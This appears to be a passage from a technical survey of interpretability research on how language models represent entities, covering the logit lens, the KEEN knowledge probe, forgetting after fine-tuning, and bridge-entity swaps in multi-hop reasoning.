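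Llama models avoid this by putting a special start token in the first position. Qwen and Pythia have no such token, so a one-token subject with nothing before it takes the first position. A longer name is safer because its last token comes later, but its first token still loses most of its content within a few layers. That could make wrong namesakes more common, since "Rolf" would have only those few layers to pass its information to later tokens. A simple test would be to compare the lists for "Rolf Thommessen" with and without a newline before the name.

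### English words from prompts in other languages

When the prompt is in French or Chinese, the top tokens are often English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for flower. The model correctly answered 花, but the logit lens showed "flower" as the top token in the middle layers.

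In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, the readings were close to uniform for the first 40 layers. English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese in the last ten. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the model's final output, so it would have removed the English they were looking for.

Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts than that the model translates everything into English, which made up 89.7 per cent of its training data. On their account, English words have rows in the unembedding matrix that are closer to those concepts. A vector for the idea of a flower would then give "flower" a higher score than 花 without being in any language. Thailand may be in Sukarno's list for a similar reason, because its row is close to the right word's. Most of each middle-layer vector also lay in directions that barely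 affect the token scores, so the English words describe only a small part of it.

Tokenisation probably contributes too, since a word split into several tokens can't appear whole in a list of top tokens. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, but only 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian were. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese rose at about the same time as English, while for the other languages English rose first.

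Later studies found that the amount of English depends on the model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, most of all in Gemma 2 27B and least in the more multilingual Aya-23 35B. Other languages can appear instead of English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to models answering English science questions. CAT-Thinking, a model trained to reason in Japanese, showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers, while two others showed many Chinese ones. However, the lens is least reliable in early layers, and if a vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, even noise will produce some.

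The language of the top tokens also depends on the method used to read the vectors. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same vectors with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a third method that compares each vector with clusters of vectors from text in each language. The logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the other two favoured the language of the task. Neither alternative is neutral, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output and the clusters come from the languages of the input texts. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to decide between the three methods.

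An intervention avoids part of this problem. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found texts that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, copying the vector at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. A vector from a completely different text worked just as well.

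The content of the text mattered only from layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the vector from the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while copying a vector from another question left accuracy near chance. The choice of a particular non-English language came later, at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

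This seems to partly conflict with the idea that English appears because the concept is closest to an English word, since here the switch to English comes before the content and doesn't depend on it. Both could be true, because the experiments use different models and tasks. They also concern the position where the model is about to answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the vector at the end of a subject's name.

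It makes sense to treat translations of a word in a subject's list as the same attribute. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages before comparing layers. Without a step like this, a French prompt about the Brandenburg Gate could rank "Germany" 3rd and still count as a failure because "Allemagne" ranks 600th.

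## Estimating how much a model knows about an entity from its tokens

Searching a subject's vector for one particular answer goes wrong when the vector represents a different entity with the same name, or when the answer starts with an uninformative token such as "University". *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) avoids this problem by using the scores of all the vocabulary tokens for a subject. A small trained probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) takes these scores and predicts what share of questions about the subject the model will answer correctly.

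### From token scores to a predicted accuracy

For a subject s, the procedure is:

1. Run the prompt "This document describes [s]" through the model. The opening words keep the subject out of the first position, where vectors behave abnormally.
2. Keep the vector at the subject's last token at three consecutive layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. In the 48-layer GPT-2 these are layers 35 to 37, by which point Mark Messier's list was full of hockey words.
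3. Project each vector onto the vocabulary with the logit lens.
4. Rescale each token's score at each layer so that the lowest-scoring subject gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Average the three layers to get one number per token, z.
5. Multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results, and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

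Suppose there are only two tokens, "Senator" with a weight of 2 and the fragment "lys" with a weight of −3. A subject with rescaled scores of 0.7 and 0.3 gets a total of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, and a predicted accuracy of 0.62. A subject with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 gets −1.3, and a predicted accuracy of 0.21.

Because of the rescaling, a high score for "Senator" means that the token scores higher for this subject than for most other subjects. The token can still be thousands of places from the top of the subject's list. The rescaling also removes the advantage of tokens that the lens ranks highly for every subject.

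The data came from PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata entities that range from famous to obscure. Gottesman and Geva sampled 3,472 entities and split them into 2,223 for training, 555 for development and 694 for testing. They extended the questions to 42 relations, such as place of birth, director and record label. Each entity had five or six questions on average. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the answer, for any wording of the question.

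These are the correlations with the model's accuracy on the test entities, across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna families:

| Input to the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Output of the last MLP sublayer | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Output of the last attention sublayer | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Projected scores of 50 tokens | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Projected scores of all tokens | 0.58 to 0.68 |
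| The same vectors without projection | 0.58 to 0.68 |

With a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68, the probe accounts for 34 to 46 per cent of the variation in accuracy. That is a lot for an estimate made before the model generates anything, but the estimate for any one entity can still be far off. Estimates tend to be too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well.

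Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the accuracy scores. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about an entity, its score on five or six random ones would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so even a perfect measure of its knowledge would correlate imperfectly with that score.

Comparing KEEN with raw page views overstates its advantage over popularity, because page views are extremely skewed and a few very famous entities can dominate the correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used a thresholded logarithm of page views, KEEN still did clearly better in almost every setting, but not in predicting the share of correct claims in biographies written by Vicuna 13B. In that setting, popularity's correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN.

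### Readable, but no more accurate

The unprojected vectors do as well as the projected ones for a simple algebraic reason. Leaving out the normalisation and rescaling, a weighted sum of token scores is

θ · (W_U h) = (W_Uᵀ θ) · h

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original vector, so every probe on the token scores is equivalent to some probe on the vector, and the projection can't add information. Gottesman and Geva used it because they wanted each weight to correspond to a word instead of a coordinate with no known meaning. They didn't expect it to improve accuracy.

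Those weights are less informative than they appear, though, because many different sets of weights give the same predictions. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in a vector. If "Senator" and "Congress" always rose and fell together, the probe could split the weight between them in any proportion. With only 2,223 training entities, even more sets of weights fit the data equally well. A large weight on "Senator" shows that the probe uses that token, but other tokens might have worked as well.

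To get a shorter list, the researchers kept the 50 tokens with the largest positive or negative weights and trained a new probe on those alone. This lowered the correlation by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. The new probe performed about as well as one trained on the last attention output. Using more tokens gave diminishing returns.

Unlike the top-50 lists behind the attributes rate, these 50 tokens are the same for every subject, wherever they rank.

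### "Senator" and Chelsea Clinton

In Pythia 12B, the influential tokens with positive weights include "Senator", "Players", "Statistical" and "nationality". In Vicuna 13B they include "Movie", "athlet", "kick" and "GitHub". The paper gives examples of entities with high scores for some of these tokens:

| Model and token | Entity | Rescaled token score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, "Senator" | Rand Paul | 0.84 | 0.55 |
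| | Amin Amidu Sulemana | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Chelsea Clinton | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| | Beau Biden | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| | Average entity | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pythia 12B, "Players" | AC Milan | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Moneyball | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | Average entity | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Vicuna 13B, "Movie" | Iron Man 3 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| | Average entity | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna 13B, "athlet" | Chariots of Fire | 0.84 | 0.63 |
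| | The Cowboys | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | Average entity | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Pythia answers more questions than average about all four entities under "Senator", although only Rand Paul has held the office. Chelsea Clinton's mother and Beau Biden's father were senators, and Sulemana is a politician in Ghana, which has no senate.

The token "Senator" works well as a sign that the model was trained on text about Chelsea Clinton, even though she is not a senator. The probe only has to learn that the model tended to have high accuracy on training entities with high scores for that token. A plausible reason is that the model's training data included a great deal of text about American politics, and anyone whose vector lies close to that topic, as Clinton's does, probably appeared in much of that text.

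If "The Cowboys" refers to the 1972 film, its high score for "athlet" probably comes from the Dallas football team. The prediction of above-average knowledge would still be right.

Category words may also predict accuracy because different kinds of entity get different questions. Politicians get questions about their citizenship and occupation, which a model can often guess from a name, while films get questions about their screenwriters. The token "senator" could therefore predict high accuracy partly because the questions about politicians are easier. Testing the probe only on people with the same types of question would show how much of the correlation remains.

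The tokens with negative weights are mostly fragments, numbers and abbreviations, such as "lys", "jo", "16" and "istol". They generally ranked above the positive tokens for entities on which the model got every question wrong, and below them for entities on which it got every question right. Gottesman and Geva suggest that such fragments indicate gaps in the model's knowledge, since a vector with little information promotes less meaningful tokens. But the negative tokens also include ordinary words, such as "circadian", "book" and "hurt". Fragments could also reflect spelling, because tokenizers often split obscure names into more pieces.

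Without further training, the probe's estimate also predicted results on a new task, the share of correct claims in model-written biographies, with correlations of 0.57 for Pythia 12B and 0.61 for Vicuna 13B. The 50-token version had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48. The estimate was also lower for entities about which the model more often used phrases such as "I don't know".

Gottesman and Geva say the probe's main limit is that it can't identify which facts the model knows. For example, it might predict that 55 per cent of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it wouldn't show that the model can't name his military academy.

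A related probe answers an even coarser question, namely whether the model has met the name before. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, replaced real names with invented ones from similar backgrounds and trained a classifier on the vector at the name's last token. In Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters, a random real name got a higher score than a random invented one over 90 per cent of the time. The models nevertheless preferred specific answers for invented people, even when a vaguer one would have been safe. (Another language model made up the names, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise its style.)

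### After fine-tuning, accuracy fell and the estimates held

Gottesman and Geva also tested whether KEEN's estimates change when the model itself changes. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B separately for each of 20 entities on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity, using a method that trains less than 0.5 per cent of the parameters. They did not retrain the probe. For the entities in the new text, the model's accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN estimate by 0.18.

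For 256 other entities, accuracy fell but the estimates stayed about the same. The probe may have failed to detect a real loss of knowledge, or the vectors may still have held information that the model no longer expressed.

To find out, the researchers took the model trained on the page about Adil Shamoo and selected 85 other entities whose accuracy had dropped without a drop in the estimate. Their average accuracy had gone from 0.50 to 0.24, while the estimate had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. Two patching experiments, related to Patchscopes, then bypassed some of the later layers:

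- **Subject vectors only.** They copied the vectors at the subject's tokens from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model into layer 30 of the same model. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level.
- **All vectors.** They copied the vectors at every position of the question from the same layers into layer 30 of the original model. Accuracy rose by 0.27, to within 0.03 of its original level.

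Gottesman and Geva conclude that the fine-tuned model's later layers suppress information that its middle layers still encode. If so, a subject's vector can still support an answer that the model no longer gives. Similarly, the attribute lens still favoured "London" after Oslo had appeared twice in the prompt as the capital of England.

The experiments support this, but the recovery figures are probably too high. An answer counted as recovered if patching from any of the four layers produced it, so the patched model had four attempts at each question. For some entities, patching did more than restore lost answers. The original model's accuracy on the entity "Recovery" was 0.17, but the patched accuracies were 0.67 and 0.50. For "A Whole New World", accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 when the researchers patched the subject's vectors. Giving the original model the same four attempts would show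 how much of the gain comes from the method.

The second experiment also provides little evidence about the subject's vector in particular, because it copies the vector at the end of the question too, and attention may have already moved the answer there by layer 20. The first experiment is better in this respect, but it leaves only the last layers to process the copied vectors, so the size of its recovery is surprising.

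The 85 entities can't show how common this kind of suppression is either, because the researchers chose entities that had the pattern they wanted to explain.

### Hidden or erased

Later work gives a possible mechanism. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. During fine-tuning, its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data included nothing from A, so the recovery had to come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

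They attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old vectors share. Suppose an old subject's city scores are 5 for Rome and 2 for Boston, and fine-tuning on people from Boston adds 4 to Boston's score for every subject. The model now answers "Boston", by 6 to 5. The shift doesn't change how this subject's scores differ from those of other subjects, and subtracting the shared 4 restores "Rome". In the trained transformer, removing the shared shift eliminated the collapse.

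The partial recovery comes from normalisation. At first the shift helps the model with the new people, but normalisation fixes a vector's length, so a large shift shrinks the components that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow decline at the end.

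A shared shift could explain why KEEN's estimates held, since it would change them all by the same amount, possibly close to zero. It would also make top-k lists from a fine-tuned model harder to interpret, because words from the new training data could rise in every subject's list. Subtracting the average change across many subjects would be a sensible first check. Nobody appears to have tested either point on KEEN.

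Some forgetting is of a different kind. In the same experiments, the shared shift had little effect on the answers in B, but they eroded steadily as the model learned new facts with the same answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in ordinary models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

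How much the new facts harmed old knowledge depended greatly on the names of the new entities. Learning facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model worse on real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when their representations overlap. Their accuracy figures don't show whether the old facts were erased or only hidden, but they also found that the representations of the other entities drift during ordinary fine-tuning. This is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning leaves a subject's vector intact, as it seemed to for the 85 entities.

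A probe's score can also stay steady while it becomes harder for the network to use the information the probe measures. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned artificial grammars and then trained on data that left out some of the rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. This slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly.

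### Recognising an answer without producing it

Even without fine-tuning on new facts, models can also encode facts that they don't express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that reads its internal vectors. If the classifier yields a higher share than any output-based score, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

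One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. "Volvo" still ranks above three of the wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so the score from these probabilities is 3/8. The internal classifier ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones and scores 8/8.

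Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal measure was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external one. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The classifier reads a vector that the model computes after it has received both the question and a candidate answer. The result is therefore evidence that the model can recognise the answer, but not that the answer was already in the subject's vector, where KEEN or a top-k list could have detected it.

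Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap without access to vectors. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded, but all four to count as known. Still, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that models in this class couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they hadn't encoded.

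Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. Since KEEN learns from accuracy, a low estimate for an obscure person could reflect poor recall as well as missing knowledge.

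A model that answers a question wrongly can sometimes correct itself with a very small hint. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English. It worked for about two-thirds of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and for less than a third when it had ranked below 1,000th. The hint also narrows down the possible answers, so not every correction reveals a stored fact. But when the correct first token ranks just below the top choice, the model can evidently often complete the answer.

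### From training text to the vector

If "Senator" predicts knowledge because the model has read a lot about American politics, the training text should contain a lot about it. Page views are only a rough measure of how much the training text covers an entity, and searching the text for names is unreliable. A search for "Buffalo" finds the animal, the city and the football team, but misses passages that call the team "the Bills".

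*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the entities throughout English Wikipedia, including where the text refers to them only by a pronoun or a description. It then trained 12 models on that text, with up to 1 billion parameters, and saved them at regular intervals during training. For any entity, a researcher can look up which training steps mentioned it and compare the model before and after those steps.

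In the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on PopQA followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed page views or the number of passages mentioning either one alone. This kind of joint count would be a much harder baseline for KEEN to beat than page views were.

Frequency only partly explained which facts the model knew. It learned some that occurred in ten passages or fewer, and forgot some that occurred in more than 1,000. Among the very frequent facts, it did better when the text named both entities explicitly instead of using a pronoun or an alias.

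These experiments connect the training text to the model's answers. Gottesman and colleagues propose using their models to connect the text to internal vectors too, but most of that work remains to be done. Merullo and colleagues have done part of it by showing that co-occurrence is linked to good linear maps in OLMo, even early in training. Applying KEEN to the saved LMEnt models would test the connection for individual entities. If KEEN measures what a model has learned about Chelsea Clinton, and not just what kind of person she is, its estimate for her should rise after the training steps that mention her and stay level after steps about other politicians' families.

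## Subjects that are described without being named

All the subjects so far were named in the prompt, so some of the words in their lists could come from the name itself, as "Roman" in a name should bring up "Rome". A description rules this out. If a prompt mentions "the animal that spins webs" and the model's vectors give "spider" a high score, the word must have come from the model rather than the prompt.

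Researchers usually study descriptions that don't name their subject with two-step questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The unnamed entity that links the two steps, here the spider, is called the bridge entity.

A high score for "spider" would still be weak evidence that the model works this way. "Spider" and "web" occur together so often that association alone could raise the score, and the model may reach the answer in another way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because Johansson was born in 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games. But a model could give that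 answer just because her name often occurs near "United States", without working out the year.

### The singer of "Superstition"

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for bridge entities in three sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To measure how strongly the model recalls him, they applied the logit lens to h, the vector at the last token of the description, and took the log probability of the first token of his name:

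recall = log softmax(W_U norm(h)), read at "Stevie"

They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Wonder, and checked whether the score was higher with the original. They changed either the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

For the second step, they tested whether stronger recall of Wonder makes the model answer more as it would if the prompt named him. They compared the output for the two-step prompt with the output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", using a consistency score that is higher when the two distributions are more alike. They then nudged h in the direction g that increases recall fastest:

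h(α) = h + αg

The test counts as a success if consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, that is, if the dot product of g and the gradient of the consistency score is positive.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| More recall increases consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

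These are the figures for the best layer in each case. The first step improves with model size and the second does not.

None of the tests requires "Stevie" to be near the top of the list. A rise from rank 9,000 to rank 8,000 or a tiny increase in consistency could count as a success. The 71 per cent for the smallest model comes from its last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction. No attention follows that layer, so the vector there can't affect the answer a few words later.

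The comparison with another song has another weakness. The description ends with the song's title, so the vector is also the subject representation of "Superstition". Because the singer is an ordinary attribute of a song, "Stevie" could score well even if the word "singer" had no effect. Changing the relation is a better test because it keeps the song the same, and it gives a clearly lower figure in the two smaller models.

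Yang and colleagues also counted how often both steps succeeded on the same prompt. For the smallest model, this was 46 per cent when the song was changed and 38 per cent when the relation was changed, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Multiplying the two steps' separate success rates gives about 45 and 40 per cent, which is how often both would succeed if the steps were independent. The combined figures therefore add almost nothing to the separate ones.

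Results vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. For prompts such as "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president", recall of the bridge entity was higher than with another anthem in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, and increasing recall raised consistency in 82 to 89 per cent. Models may well use the bridge entity for some types of question and hardly at all for others.

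### Answers that come too late

A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, but still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model sometimes identifies Lennon at too late a layer. The layers after it may not be able to supply the second fact.

The researchers began with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six Llama and Pythia models. To remove shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still gave the right answer when part of it was missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

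One study used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a second prompt and lets the model write about it, instead of a top-k list. At the last token of a description such as "the performer of Imagine", this recovered the entity described, called the bridge entity, in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. For correctly answered questions, the entity first appeared on average between a seventh and a third of the way through the layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In the early layers, Patchscopes recovered the entity even though it was not among the top tokens of the vocabulary projection, so a researcher who read only those tokens would have missed it.

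However, as in other uses of Patchscopes, the model may have recalled the entity only during the second run. Each source layer also had many chances to succeed, because the researchers inserted its vector at every layer and sampled three texts each time, for a total of 96 attempts in a 32-layer model.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the entity appeared an average of 0.2 to 3 layers later when the answer was wrong. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

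The more direct test is back-patching, which gives the model extra layers to work with:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one position after a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, but put the saved vector into the same position at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

When Biran and colleagues did this at the end of the description, it corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model. At the end of the prompt, it corrected 36 to 62 per cent.

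These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some answers may have changed to the right one by luck. Applying equally large but unrelated changes the same number of times would show how many. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the end of the prompt than at the end of the description, which suggests that late identification of Lennon isn't the main problem there. These models may instead retrieve the second fact too late.

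Both studies used models that are now old. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) re-examines whether the steps follow one another through the layers, using questions with up to four steps, and considers a probabilistic explanation as an alternative.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Nudging a vector slightly towards "Stevie" is a weak intervention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made a stronger one by replacing the bridge entity with another, then checked whether the model gave the answer that fit the replacement. They used the Jacobian lens, which corrects a vector for the later layers before scoring words.

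At each layer, the lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. To swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, the procedure is:

1. Take the lens's directions for the two tokens, v_spider and v_ant.
2. Find the amounts of each direction, c₁ and c₂, that together best match the residual-stream vector h. The rest of h is at right angles to both directions.
3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of h unchanged.
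4. Do this at every token position over a range of layers, and let the model run on.

In symbols, with the two directions as the columns of V and V† as its pseudoinverse:

c = V†h

new h = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, suppose v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 5). Then h contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same remainder, which gives (2.3, 2.4, 5).

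The second step is necessary because the two directions overlap. The plain dot product of h with v_ant is 2.3, so "ant" looks almost as strong as "spider" at 3.3. Most of that 2.3 comes from the overlap, just as Thailand could score well for Sukarno because its row resembles Indonesia's. The pseudoinverse separates the two contributions.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the swap changed the top answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the top answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

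This result is much more convincing than a drop in accuracy would be. Almost any damage to a vector can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but random damage would rarely produce the number of legs on the animal the researchers chose.

### Is the answer hidden in the swap?

The swap could also work without the model looking up anything about ants. If the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6", swapping the animals also partly swaps the answers.

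Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the animal swap worked only because it contained some of the answer. They swapped either the bridge entities, such as the animal, or the answers, over different ranges of layers. If that explanation were right, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge entity swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal first and then finding the number of legs.

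Neel Nanda considers a related explanation. For the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general notion of Frenchness with the notion of a capital city, without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping France would then change the Frenchness that Paris also depends on. Nanda thinks this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because swapping the intermediate (France) worked better than swapping the answer (Paris) in the layers between the two steps. In the Qwen 3.6 27B replication, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined, so the evidence that the model takes two separate steps is weaker for Qwen.

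Arithmetic is a useful check because the same number can play different roles. In "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A fixed overlap between the direction for 63 and the direction for one answer couldn't produce both results.

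### The part that the lens can name

The two token directions make up a small part of the vector, so the model could also represent the spider in ways that no vocabulary token captures. To find out how much the rest of the vector contributes, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge entity without the lens. For each entity, such as China, they averaged the vectors from various prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all entities.

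They then split the result in two. The readable part was the best approximation using up to 25 of the lens's token directions, and it accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The remainder contained everything else. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| The two token directions alone | 60% |
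| The readable part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original values | 6% |

The fall from 28 to 6 per cent suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the readable tokens. When later layers could not write those tokens, the remainder rarely changed the answer.

This is strong evidence that the readable part matters more than the remainder, but it doesn't show that the remainder is irrelevant. In the last row, the readable part still represents the original entity, which conflicts with the remainder. Without that conflict, the remainder might be enough to produce an answer. The split between the two parts also depends on the lens and on the limit of 25 directions.

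The researchers also removed readable content by zeroing the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

### Finding the word and finding the direction

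The logit lens can also find many bridge entities. On one question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", both lenses found "Mars" in the later layers of Sonnet 4.5. Before about 58 per cent of the way through the model, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah", while the Jacobian lens found "color", the kind of answer the question needs. The Jacobian lens was only modestly better at finding the entity across all the two-step questions.

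The difference was larger when Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the model. Removing the entity's direction changed the output about twice as much with the Jacobian lens as with the logit lens or the tuned lens, and swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models. A lens can therefore identify the right entity even when its direction for that entity only roughly matches the one the later layers use.

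Some of this advantage is built into the Jacobian lens, because its directions come from average effects on the output. But those averages come from unrelated text, and they measure how a vector promotes the word "ant", whereas the swap makes the model output "6". In 2024, *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* took a similar approach, using the logit lens to find bridge entities and editing along its directions to change the answers.

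*J-Space* (2026) reports a similar gap between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in an independent test on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. This result covers one prompt, and the article reports no swap, so it shows that the word is readable in Gemma but not that Gemma uses it.

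### "Spanish" in four tasks

Passages that never name their own language illustrate the difference between a word that can be read from a model's representations and one the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight such passages in various languages and set four kinds of task. They then swapped the language for another, such as Spanish for French, at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
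|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The language's name was readable at similar rates in all four tasks. Swapping it almost always changed the answers in the first two tasks but had little effect in the other two. The top tokens could therefore look the same whether or not the model was using the name for its current task.

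The model must represent Spanish somehow to write it, either in a form this swap doesn't affect or at positions outside the question. The result shows only that this direction, at these tokens, isn't necessary for continuing the passage.

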